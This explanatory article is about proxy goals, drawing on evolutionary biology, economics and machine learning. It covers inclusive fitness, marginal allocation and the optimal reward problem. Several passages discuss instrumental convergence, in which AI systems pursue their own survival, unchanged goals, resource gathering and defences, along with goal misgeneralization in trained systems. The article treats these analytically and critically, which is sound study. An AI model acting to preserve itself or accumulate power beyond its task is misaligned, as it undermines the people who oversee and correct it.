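# Proxy goals and the objectives they serve: descendants, money and instrumental convergence

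## Final goals, instrumental goals and proxies

A proxy goal is a goal that an agent has, or is given, because pursuing it has tended to serve some other objective. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about results, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Biologists, economists and researchers in artificial intelligence study proxy goals because pursuing a proxy can stop serving the objective behind it.

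A couple with the health and income to raise six children may choose to have two. Natural selection, the process by which gene variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common, shaped the couple and their desires, but they do not aim to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. A woman of sixty with more savings than she will ever spend may still work weekends to add to them. Money helps with almost any plan, but more of it would not help with any plan she still has.

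Both goals seem disconnected from their purpose. The woman's money was supposed to serve purposes of her own, whereas the purpose behind the couple's goal was never theirs.

### Whose goal, and what for

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it expects it to help achieve another goal. For example, a man who takes a bus only to see a friend stops wanting the ride if the friend cancels. Goals can change from one kind to the other. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the example of someone who decides to have a child without much liking children, and who correctly predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

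A selector is the process or person that shapes an agent by keeping some variants and discarding others. Examples include natural selection, a dog breeder, and the training of a neural network, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a program and keeps the adjustments that improve a score. The selector's objective is the quantity by which it keeps or discards variants. For natural selection, "objective" is shorthand, since nobody has it in mind. A human designer does have an intention, which may differ from the selector's objective. If a breeder hopes for healthy dogs but picks puppies by their coats, the designer's intention is health and the selector's objective is coats.

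Whether a goal is final or instrumental depends on why the agent pursues it now, while whether it is a proxy depends on how the agent came to have it. So a goal can be both final and a proxy, and many human goals seem to be. In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the taste for sweet food. An animal that eats sugar in autumn stores fat that helps it survive the winter and mate in spring, but it doesn't reason about any of this. It eats an apple because it wants the sweet taste.

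People also set proxies for one another on purpose. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) gives the example of a school authority that rewards test scores because it cares about education. Such a measure is rarely exact even at the start. *Proxyeconomics*, a paper on competition for measured success, attributes this to limits of time and money. For example, journal editors want to know whether a study's result will hold up when others repeat it, but they have to accept or reject the study years before anyone can tell.

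An agent can increase a proxy without having it as a goal. In the table, children are a proxy for the spread of genes, and money is a proxy for the things it buys.

| The agent... | Children | Money |
|---|---|---|
| wants the proxy for its own sake | Parents who love having children around them | A miser who enjoys watching the balance grow |
| wants the proxy as a means | Farmers who need hands in the fields and care in old age | A saver putting together the deposit on a house |
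| produces the proxy as a by-product | A couple who want sex and conceive without meaning to | A surgeon who would operate for nothing and draws a large salary |

Agents in the three rows can behave alike for a long time, until conditions change. Contraception prevents the accidental births, and a state pension weakens the farmers' reason for a large family, while parents who love children for their own sake may carry on as before. To predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, we therefore need to know which row it is in, which may not be clear from its past behaviour.

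### What natural selection selects for

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness, a fuller answer than the usual "having children", which leaves out relatives. Inclusive fitness is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, counting its own offspring and its effect on the offspring of relatives, weighted by relatedness. In *An Evolutionary View of Family Conflict and Cooperation*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom (2003) explains the relatedness of two animals as the probability that a rare gene in one also appears in the other. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for full cousins.

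Suppose a woman forgoes one child of her own, and the time and money she saves allow her full sister to raise three children more than she otherwise would. The effect on the woman's inclusive fitness is

−1 + (1/2 × 3) = +1/2,

so selection would favour a gene that inclines people to make this trade. With two extra nieces the trade breaks even. If she helped a cousin instead, she would need more than eight extra children to come out ahead. The general condition, Hamilton's rule, is that relatedness times benefit must exceed cost; Bergstrom writes it *kb* > *c*.

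The sum counts only what the woman brings about. Having twenty nieces rather than two doesn't make her fitter unless she did something that added to their number. *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* corrects an argument that overlooked this. The sum also excludes children she has thanks to other people's help, because they are already counted in the helpers' sums.

Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show how counting help twice leads to wrong predictions. Suppose a gene causes its carriers to give up *c* offspring each so that their full siblings gain *b* in total. The gene spreads only when *b*/2 exceeds *c*. If a carrier gets credit both for the help it gives and for the help it receives from siblings with the same gene, the benefit comes to *b*/2 + *b*/2, and the gene seems to spread whenever *b* exceeds *c*. When *c* is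 1 and *b* is 1.5, this double counting predicts that the gene will spread, when it will actually disappear.

Wild and West argue against a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an organism's own offspring along with the help it gives. Its proponents, Fromhage and Jennions, accept that this counts some offspring twice but consider the error negligible when the gene seldom affects behaviour; Wild and West disagree that it is negligible. The dispute is about how to count offspring, and on either measure the couple with two children would want something other than the selector's objective. More importantly, Wild and West claim only that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximize their fitness, and they treat even that as an approximation. That claim is about how organisms are built, and it leaves open what any of them want.

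### Why "descendants" is ambiguous

Even without counting relatives, it is unclear which descendants to count. Bergstrom calls the expected number of children who reach adulthood "a reasonable first cut". But parents who have fewer children may raise healthier and richer ones, who have more children themselves, and then grandchildren are the better measure. The same reasoning applies to great-grandchildren. *Different proxies, different stories?*, a study of bighorn sheep, compares seven measures of reproductive success, from births to a ewe's share of the gene pool two generations later. The average ewe gave birth between six and seven times and weaned between four and five lambs, so even the first two measures give different totals.

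In *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023) tested how well several such measures predict a person's long-term genetic contribution. They used family records from two Swiss parishes to estimate what share of each parish's 1990 gene pool came from each of 2,230 people born about ten generations earlier. The number of children a person had explained 28% of the variation in that share. Counting only children who survived to adulthood raised the figure to 32%, and counting grandchildren raised it to 57%. Lifespan explained 13%.

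The number of children a person has is a noisy proxy for the long-run spread of their genes, though Young and colleagues found little bias in it. The number of grandchildren has a built-in advantage as a predictor because grandchildren are a generation closer to the outcome. The method doesn't count descendants who moved away, which makes every measure look worse than it would if they could be traced. Still, most of the variation in the outcome is unrelated to how many children a person had.

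So the couple's choice of two children over six does not by itself show how well they have done by the selector's objective. Two children who have four children each would produce eight grandchildren, while six who have one each would produce six. Whether small families make up the difference in practice is an empirical question, and in the Swiss records children from larger families did slightly better than those from smaller ones.

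### Two gaps

The couple illustrate what can be called the selection gap, in which a selector favours one thing and the agent it has shaped wants another. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap is designed to hold water in, but it has no goal. On their account, most organisms, such as plants, are closer to the bottle cap than to a person with plans. Humans do have goals, but they tend not to care how common their gene variants are in the population, so they may decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy and say that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

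In their toy example from machine learning, a program learns to find its way through mazes. Its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, gives one point for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so a program that has learned to seek doors gets the same score as one that has learned to seek red things, and the score cannot distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second program will go skilfully to the red objects. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If the programmers had really wanted the program to find a way out of the building, there would be a separate mismatch between their intention and the reward function.

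A selection gap, where agents want something other than what they were selected to achieve, need not affect what they achieve. The red-seeking program scores perfectly until the doors change colour. Similarly, Bergstrom argues that the preferences that leave people the most descendants in the long run are probably not for children alone, since a mother who also wants good food, rest and useful friends will be better able to raise the children she has. So the fact that natural selection gave people other desires doesn't prove that those desires leave them with fewer descendants.

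The woman's savings serve an objective of her own. The usefulness of a means is how much one more unit of it raises the expected attainment of the objective. An agent pursues a means proportionally if it puts effort into that means until another unit of effort would serve the objective better elsewhere. If the agent puts in more or less effort than this, there is a pursuit gap. An agent can easily put in too little. For example, a man has a pursuit gap if he turns down a well-paid extra shift when he cannot afford dental work he badly wants and would mind the toothache more than the extra hours.

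It is hard to be sure that the woman has a pursuit gap. Her money may have uses that an observer misses. Bostrom notes that people accumulate wealth for status, friends and influence, and some for altruistic ends. Or she may have come to want money for its own sake. In the discussion under the online essay *Against Instrumental Convergence*, one reader insists that people value money only for what it helps them achieve. The essay's author replies that many seem to find it rewarding in itself and then do not know what to do with it. If that is true of her, she is getting what she wants, and working weekends for it is not a mistake about means. She has a pursuit gap only if money is still a means for her and she either overrates it or keeps earning out of habit.

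Either gap can exist without the other. A composer who plans all their time and spending around writing music, and doesn't want children, has a wide selection gap but no pursuit gap. Someone who wants only a long line of descendants, but loses the family farm through carelessness, has a wide pursuit gap but no selection gap.

### Instrumental convergence

In 2012, Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents, including AI systems, are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these would raise their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He called this thesis instrumental convergence. His candidates for such goals are the agent's own survival, keeping its final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, more computers would help a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi, and would also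 help one whose goal was to cure a disease. Money is probably the nearest equivalent among human goals.

The instrumental convergence thesis infers what an agent will probably do from what is useful to it. The pursuit gap lies between those two, and critics have examined this step. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, for example, examines it using decision theory. The selection gap enters earlier, because it makes a trained system's final goals hard to know. Bostrom claims that some of the system's behaviour would still be predictable, because a sufficiently capable system could have reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself, whether or not anyone had built it to want either.

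## What it means to pursue something in proportion to its usefulness

Having a reason to gather resources doesn't determine how much effort to spend gathering them. A sensible agent decides that by their marginal usefulness, the gain from one more unit, which is what "usefulness" has meant so far. The total usefulness of a means is how much worse the agent would do with none of it. A cook would struggle with no salt at all, but a second kilo adds almost nothing, so it would be foolish to spend the week's budget on salt.

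### The rule

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall gives the example of a housewife who divides a limited supply of yarn between socks and vests. She has divided it well if the last bundle she put into socks did as much good as the last bundle she put into vests. Otherwise she could have gained by moving some yarn from one to the other. Marshall applies the same rule to money, including the choice between spending now and spending later.

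In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), William Stanley Jevons applied similar reasoning to work. Each further hour is more tiring than the one before, and each further shilling buys something the labourer needs less. Rest competes with work for his time, and he stops working when the pleasure he gets from the last bit of pay equals the pain of earning it.

Biologists apply a version of this idea to animals that feed in one patch after another. According to the review *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience*, an animal should leave a dwindling patch once it yields food more slowly than the environment does on average, counting travel time. So it should stay longer in each patch when patches are further apart. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* cites an experiment with artificial trees in which great tits did this, so an agent can evidently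 follow the rule without being able to state it.

An agent pursues activities in proportion to their usefulness if moving a little effort from one to another would not be expected to advance the agent's objective further. This expectation is based on the evidence the agent had when it chose, so someone has not over-insured a house merely because it never burned down.

### A means that is indispensable and deserves little effort

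Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between earning money and using it. If it spends *m* hours earning and *h* hours using what it earned, it attains

*m*^0.2 × *h*^0.8.

It attains nothing without earning, however much time it has left. But the powers are below one, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the hour before, and the drop is steeper for earning. The last two columns of the table show the rate per hour at which attainment would rise with slightly more time for each activity.

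| Hours earning | Hours using | Attained | Rate for more earning | Rate for more use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.80 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.06 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.91 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.64 | 0.07 | 1.06 |

The best split is 2 hours of earning and 8 of use, where a little more time for either would add the same amount. At an even split, a little more time for use would add four times as much as a little more time for earning. Only half an hour of earning, with nine and a half hours of use, is still better than the even split (5.27 against 5).

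In this formula, the hours divide in the same ratio as the powers, one to four. Other formulas have other solutions, so "in proportion" doesn't stand for any fixed ratio. Higher pay also doesn't always mean that the agent should spend more time earning. If its hourly pay doubled, it would attain about 15% more, but it should still spend 2 hours earning.

### A means that deserves everything until the end

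Suppose an agent starts with one unit of some resource and has ten rounds. In each round it can spend some of what it has and reinvest the rest, which doubles by the next round. The amount it attains equals the total it spends.

A unit that the agent spends in the first round counts as 1. If it reinvests that unit every round until the tenth, it has 512 units to spend. The best plan is therefore to spend nothing for nine rounds and everything in the last. If it spent half of its holdings in each of the first nine rounds and the rest in the tenth, it would spend only 5.5 units in total. If it spent a tenth each time instead of half, the total would be 223, less than half of 512.

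The agent follows the same rule as before, but until the last round, reinvesting another unit is always worth more than spending it. The two never balance, so the agent reinvests everything until then. Pursuing something in proportion to its usefulness can therefore mean pursuing it to an extreme.

Plants face a similar choice between growing and making seeds. Wenk and Falster (2015) explain in *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* that in models where energy converts into growth and seeds at constant rates, the best plan is always to grow first and then put everything into one burst of reproduction. Only about a hundred kinds of tree do this, along with some palms, yuccas and a few other perennials. Most species in the studies they reviewed shift gradually towards reproduction.

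The models left out complications that can make a gradual shift the best plan. In one cactus, for example, insects destroy a larger share of the flowers when the plant puts more of its energy into reproduction, so each further seed takes more energy than the last.

Bee colonies that last a single season have to choose between raising workers, who help the colony grow, and raising males and future queens, who carry its genes into the next year. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues, 2007) models a German bee with about 50 foraging days. Each worker supplies food for 0.15 eggs a day and has a 95% chance of surviving to the next day. At those rates, a new worker needs about eight days to make up for the male or queen that the colony could have raised instead. The colony should therefore raise only workers until about eight days before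 the season ends, and only males and queens after that.

The real colonies raise both at once for a time. Biologists usually explain this as insurance against a season that ends early. But Mitesser and colleagues found that when the length of the season is uncertain, the best switch comes earlier and is no less abrupt, unless the uncertainty is extreme. Another possible explanation is that output doesn't rise in proportion to colony size, which can favour a mixture, according to *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*. The bees' behaviour may suit conditions that the simple model omits, so their departure from the model is weak evidence of a mistake.

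### When accumulation stops paying

Suppose that in the doubling example, spending brings diminishing returns within each round, and the agent's goal is to maximize the sum of the square roots of what it spends in each. It should then spend something every round, starting with about a thousandth of a unit and quadrupling the amount each time. This gives a sum of 32, compared with 22.6 for saving everything until the end. If the returns depend only on the total spent across all rounds, the agent should still save everything, even if those returns diminish, because 512 units are better than 256.

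A goal that can be completed may limit accumulation. An agent that needs 100 units has 128 by the eighth round and could stop there, but Bostrom points out that it might continue. His example is a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to check it again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, so the argument depends on the machine having no other use for the resources. If it had even a mild interest in something else that needed them, it would stop checking at some point.

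A means can also become a burden once it has served its purpose. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Delay and risk both reduce the value of reinvesting. An agent that values a unit in the next round at less than half a unit now should spend everything immediately, even though the resource doubles each round. Marshall allows for both delay and risk. A pleasure worth ten shillings today is worth six if it is a year away, has a three in four chance of arriving, and the person discounts the future at 20% a year.

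If each doubling in the example had the same 75% chance of succeeding, and the agent lost everything if one failed, reinvesting would still leave it with the most units on average, about 38. But the agent would have a more than 90% chance of ending with nothing.

How fast an agent accumulates resources depends partly on its technology. Bostrom imagines a machine that can build self-copying space probes. After launching the first probe, it could gather more resources with almost no further effort. It might keep collecting them even if its goals concerned only its home planet, where it could use the surplus to strengthen its defences. Bostrom adds that an agent without such technology may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort.

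Competition can strengthen or weaken an agent's reasons to pursue something useful. The agent loses out by waiting if a rival will take whatever it leaves, but the effort is pointless if a rival has already taken the best of it. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that when there are many strong rivals, and seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, the general usefulness of power may be a relatively poor guide to what an agent will do. A chance at near-total power would tempt most agents, unless they were already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

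### Why pursuit and usefulness differ

An agent may put more or less effort into a means than its usefulness for some objective justifies. There are at least five possible reasons.

| Reason | More effort | Less effort |
|---|---|---|
| It has other final goals | A banker stays late because she likes her colleagues | A nurse turns down overtime to sing in a choir |
| It misjudges the usefulness | A pensioner saves for a bill his insurance will cover | A student doesn't know that a certificate would double her pay |
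| It likes or dislikes the means itself | A miser enjoys watching the balance grow | A hermit finds money distasteful |
| It follows a habit or rule | A retired trader still puts away a third of his income | A stallholder packs up at four on the busiest day of the year |
| It doesn't reason from ends to means | A pet squirrel hides nuts beside a full bowl | A man runs from a dog but never has his blood pressure checked |

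The banker and the nurse have no pursuit gap, and neither do the miser and the hermit if they really feel that way about money. A habit can also be proportional when working out the best action each time would take more effort than it was worth. Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker could exploit them, but someone who never bets loses little by not fixing them.

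The man who runs from the dog resembles an example in *Against Instrumental Convergence*. The essay argues that evolution made people want to stay alive for its own sake, and that this is why they flee from a tiger but often neglect remote or unlikely dangers. If they valued survival only as a means to their other goals, a distant threat should move them according to how likely it was and how much harm it would do them.

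The author also describes a chess program that plans ahead but considers only chess moves. More computing power would help it win, but it will never try to get any, because no chess move would provide it. One reader replies that the program would still pursue whatever is widely useful within chess. That seems right, and it means an agent can reason from ends to means in one domain and not at all outside it.

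### What an observer can tell

Seeing that someone doesn't maximize money tells us very little about why, because all five reasons in the table can produce that behaviour. In the first example, an agent that maximized money would spend all ten hours earning and attain nothing, so any sensible agent stops earning sooner. The opposite mistake is just as easy, since anyone who watched the agent in the doubling example for nine rounds would think it wanted money for its own sake.

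Changes in pay don't show whether someone pursues money in proportion to its usefulness either. Jevons notes that a higher wage makes each hour of work more rewarding but also leaves the worker with less need of the next shilling, and he thought that theory alone could not determine which effect would be stronger. English workmen worked longer hours when food prices jumped early in the nineteenth century, while better-paid mill-hands in his own time preferred shorter ones. Successful solicitors and engineers worked harder than ever, which he attributed partly to the work being interesting. All of these people could have been pursuing money in proportion to its usefulness.

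An observer with enough freedom to invent final goals for an agent can make any behaviour look proportional. *Against Instrumental Convergence* raises this problem about utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. Every agent may have such a function, but the function can amount to a description of whatever the agent does. Testing whether an agent pursues something in proportion to its usefulness therefore requires evidence about the agent's objective that doesn't come from the behaviour being tested.

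An observer learns more by changing one thing at a time. For example, an observer could offer the same pay for staying at home to a woman of sixty who works weekends to add to savings she will never spend. If she wants the money, for whatever reason, she should accept. If she enjoys the work, she will go in anyway. She may also go in out of habit. If the shop then closes on Saturdays, habit alone should not lead her to look for another job, but wanting the money or the work will.

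If a woman who works long hours to save money believes a careful forecast of everything she is likely to need, and then cuts her hours, she had been overrating the money's usefulness. Someone who loves the balance itself would have no reason to change. An experimenter can also make new earnings worthless after a certain date, which separates people who want money for what it buys from people who like accumulating it. Offering her an unfamiliar way to get money, such as a refund she could claim by filling in a form, would help show whether she works out what would serve her goals or repeats what has earned her money before.

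Even under controlled conditions, results can be misleading. In *Testing a relational account of search templates in visual foraging*, people searched for targets on a screen, one patch after another. When the search was easy, most people collected every target, and the patch then ended automatically. They were still finding targets much faster than average when they left, so they seemed to give up too soon.

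## Why selection gives agents goals other than its own objective

Animals and people want many things besides descendants for their own sake, including food, sex and safety. Yet a creature that wanted only descendants would seem to serve the selector's objective best, because it could treat these things purely as means and pursue each in proportion to how much it helped. Economists and computer scientists have tried to explain why agents have these other wants, using models in which the selector shapes an agent's wants and the agent then acts on them.

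In these models, an agent that understands its world perfectly does best if it wants only descendants, but agents with a poorer understanding usually leave more descendants if they also want other things.

### A single choice

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, modelled an agent that makes one choice in its life, whether to accept or reject an option. The option might be a meal, and success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent succeeds with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. Selection therefore favours accepting whenever the true difference, *D* = *p* − *q*, is positive.

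The agent has to guess *D* from clues, such as a drought or a jealous rival beside the food, and its estimate is *d*. In the model, the agent assigns a utility of 1 to a success, 0 to a failure, and *y* to the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. If *y* is zero, the agent eats only because it expects eating to help it reproduce. If *y* is above zero, eating is also a final goal.

The agent accepts when

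*y* + *d* > 0.

With a *y* of 0.10, for example, it will eat even if it believes that eating lowers its chance of success by nine percentage points.

To find the best *y*, consider what happens if it rises slightly. The agent's choice changes only where it was almost indifferent, which is where its estimate was close to −*y*. If accepting would help on average in those cases, the higher *y* leads to more successes. If accepting would do harm on average, a lower *y* would be better. At the best *y*, neither change helps, so

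E[*D* | *d* = −*y*] = 0.

The left side is the average true difference among all the cases in which the agent's estimate is −*y*. Samuelson and Swinkels prove this condition. They assume that the average true difference never falls as the estimate rises, so selection can reach the best *y* through small mutations that make animals like steak slightly more or less.

Suppose the average true difference for a given estimate *d* is 0.05 + 0.5*d*. The agent overlooks a fixed benefit of 0.05. It also exaggerates differences: when its estimate rises by 0.10, the true difference rises by only 0.05 on average. At *d* = −*y*, the average true difference is 0.05 − 0.5*y*, and setting this to zero gives a best *y* of 0.10. The table compares this value with three others.

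| Want for the act (*y*) | The agent accepts when its estimate exceeds | Average true difference at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.025 |

In the first two rows, the agent turns down some options that would have helped it, and in the last row it accepts some that do harm.

The agent's errors affect what it does only in the cases where it hesitates, and in those cases it underestimates the act. Selection therefore makes the agent want the act, but by less than the act's average true value. If the agent's average estimate is 0.2, that value is 0.05 + (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.15. The agent then overestimates the act by 0.05 on average, but cancelling this average error would take a slight distaste for the act, a *y* of −0.05, which would be worse than a *y* of 0.15.

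### What the want makes up for

The best want covers only the part of an act's value that the agent's estimates miss. If those estimates were accurate, so that the average true difference always equalled *d*, the best *y* would be zero, however valuable the act was. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship.

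Mistakes about clear-cut cases don't matter either. An agent that thinks a feast will raise its chances by 0.9, when the true figure is 0.5, will eat the feast, just as it would if it knew the true figure.

The less informative the agent's estimates are, the stronger the want may have to be. If the formula in the example were 0.05 + 0.05*d*, the best *y* would be 1, as much as success itself. No estimate can be lower than −1, so the agent would almost always accept, whatever it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to the urge to blink, which people can resist for only a few seconds. It is hard to imagine people having reliable information that they should wait longer.

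An agent that understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do strictly better if it wanted only descendants. Its clues would still mislead it sometimes, but wanting the act as well could not improve its choices on average. Even a poor judge can do without the extra want if it is right on average in borderline cases, because *y* = 0 is best whenever the true difference averages zero across the cases where the agent estimates zero.

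### Why not give the agent better beliefs?

Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the agent must use the same rule to interpret every clue, even though some clues are much more reliable than others. Without this assumption, it seems that selection could have corrected the agent's beliefs instead of adding wants. They admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any brain's rules must be coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets.

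In one of their examples, the agent sees its exact probability of success if it accepts, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it rejects, its chance is always one in three, but its clue about that chance is pure noise, and it trusts this clue as much as the other. An agent that wants only success succeeds half the time. Adding a desire to accept for its own sake, at the best strength (*y* = 1/3), raises this to about 52.5%. An agent that knew to ignore the noise would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the added desire makes up a little under half of what the agent loses by not knowing this.

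A different rule for reading clues could make the extra want unnecessary in this one case. But if the agent meets many such situations with different odds for rejecting, no single rule works for all of them.

Selection can also change wants more easily than knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour those whose taste for carrots leads them to leave the most descendants, however complicated the reasons are. Selection would have to search through vastly more possibilities to build in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a fairly complete basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what people know about nutrition would run to thousands and probably still be less useful than our tastes.

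An individual also can't learn these things from its own life. By one estimate, a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. A woman who wanted to know which foods make for healthy babies would have only a handful of births to learn from. She could also learn very little from many years of plenty about whether famine will come next year.

The theory can explain wants that seem irrational. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that hunters had better information about the dangers of a particular hunt than about the long-run value of eating. They would then have done better to act on their own judgement when deciding whether to hunt, but to eat almost any steak in front of them. A fixed liking for steak can't produce both behaviours. In one numerical example, the best push towards accepting an option is 1/8 when it is out of sight and 3/8 when it is in view. A penalty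 of 1/4 for leaving a visible option alone can supply the difference. Many people feel something like this penalty, and put the cashews away before dinner so that they don't have to resist them.

Fear of snakes may have a similar explanation. Suppose a swamp full of venomous snakes kills one person in a thousand who cross it and gives the others no sign of danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand who eat it and makes the rest very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but someone who wrongly thinks it safe will almost certainly find out after one meal. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp safe has about a 63% chance of dying within a thousand crossings. Selection should therefore produce a stronger fear of the swamp that persists even when the person believes there are no snakes.

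These explanations are plausible but hard to test. Which desire best serves selection's objective depends on how wrong our ancestors were in borderline cases, which nobody can measure now. An agent also doesn't always need a stronger correction when its information is poorer. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case in which the agent needs a correction only in the situation where it is better informed.

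### Inherited wants and local knowledge

Natural selection can shape wants according to what helped ancestors reproduce over thousands of generations, but only the individual can see where the deer are this morning. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, asked what wants would make the best use of both kinds of information. They call the ancestral information *s* and the local information *t*. The individual never learns *s*, but its wants depend on it.

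In one of their examples, an individual must choose how hard to work. Fitness equals the return per unit of effort times the amount of effort, *x*, minus a penalty of *x*²/2, so the best amount of effort equals the expected return. The estimated return is 10 based on ancestral experience and 6 based on the individual's own observations. If both estimates are equally reliable, the best estimate is their average, 8, and the best amount of effort is also 8.

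An agent that wants only offspring chooses an effort of 6 because it estimates that 6 is best. To get it to choose 8, selection can make it want effort as well, adding 10*x* − *x*²/2 to its utility, where *x* is effort. This term grows until effort reaches 10 and then shrinks. At an effort of 8, the agent believes that a little more effort would reduce its fitness at a rate of 2 per unit, but the added term would increase at the same rate, so it stops there.

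| What the agent wants | Effort it chooses | Fitness it expects | Fitness expected from both kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring only | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Offspring and effort | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The second agent does better, but it believes it is giving up offspring by working harder than it should. The only reason it could give for the extra work is that it likes working.

The same wants can also lower an agent's effort. If its own observations suggested a return of 14, an agent that wanted only offspring would choose an effort of 14. The second agent would choose 12, which would again be right because it matches the best estimate from both kinds of information.

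The weight on the extra want should equal the precision of the ancestral information divided by the precision of the individual's own information. It is 1 in the example, where the two are equally precise, and would be 9 if the ancestral information were nine times as precise. If the individual's own information is incomparably better, the individual should want only offspring. If the ancestral information is incomparably better, the individual's beliefs about offspring should hardly affect what it does.

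Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous in total because there are so many to cross. Hikers seldom have a good reason to approach a polar bear, so an inherited fear can be enough to keep them away. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether to cross a particular one depends on what they can see there.

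Selection could also favour a desire to imitate others. In an extension of the model, a second individual watches the first before choosing. If all the information is equally reliable, the second should change its action by two-thirds of a unit for each one-unit change in the first's action. If the ancestral information is ten times as precise as either individual's own, the response rises to eleven-twelfths of a unit, because the first's choice then mostly reflects the ancestral information. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but were much harder to train to fear flowers.

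An agent that knew *s* as well as *t* could want only offspring and still make the best choice. Alternatively, selection could dictate the best action for every possible observation, so the agent wouldn't need to think. Rayo and Robson consider both unrealistic. People are not born knowing that children benefit when their parents have compatible immune systems, but compatible mates appear to smell good to them. An animal that can reason about its surroundings probably needs less built into it than one with an immense list of instructions.

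In Rayo and Robson's model, the right wants lead to choices as good as those the agent would make if it knew everything, while the wants in Samuelson and Swinkels's model correct only part of the agent's error. But Rayo and Robson acknowledge that evolution may have settled on wants by historical accident. Their result explains why there was no selection pressure to replace wants once they worked, but it doesn't show that selection had to produce them.

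### Searching for the best reward

To test whether agents do better when they want things other than fitness, computer scientists can build agents with different wants and compare their results. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) set out what became known as the optimal reward problem, which is to find the reward function that leads a given learning program to the highest average fitness, on a given measure, across a range of environments. The reward function can stand in for the agent's wants because the program estimates which actions will bring it the most reward and usually takes them. The best reward function can't do worse than one that rewards fitness alone, since that is one of the candidates. The experiments show how much better it does and what it rewards.

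In their first experiment, a program moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one whenever it ate. Drinking added nothing, but the program couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. They simulated the program's lifetime with each one in many randomly chosen environments, then compared the average fitness.

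The best reward function gave the program −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 when it had just eaten. The program therefore had a reason to avoid thirst for its own sake. Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and programs with much larger penalties avoided thirst but ate too seldom.

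In the second experiment, food was inside closed boxes, and the program had to open a box and eat at once, or the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the program's life. Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions for this task. The best one penalized hunger less beside a box that was just opening than anywhere else. The program therefore spent the first half of its life going back and forth opening empty boxes, and had already learned to open them when food appeared. A program rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

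*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, attributes this advantage partly to the program's short life. A program rewarded only for eating could have learned the best behaviour if it had enough time in an unchanging environment and a good enough learning method.

The paper also describes an experiment in which more time would not have helped. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. It can't see the worm until it reaches the right end, and after each meal a new worm appears at one of the other two ends. The bird plans ahead, but it assumes that its current surroundings tell it everything relevant, so it doesn't keep track of where it has already looked.

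When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it found 1.1 worms on average in 10,000 steps, because it got stuck expecting worms in places where it had found them before. A bird that moved at random found 60.5, and a bird with the best reward function found 408.7. That function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird hadn't done recently, so its main motive was something like curiosity.

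Programmers often add temporary rewards, called shaping rewards, that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues argue that these would not help the bird. Given its mistaken picture of the world, the best behaviour under the reward for eating is the one that gets it stuck, so it needs a lasting reward for something else.

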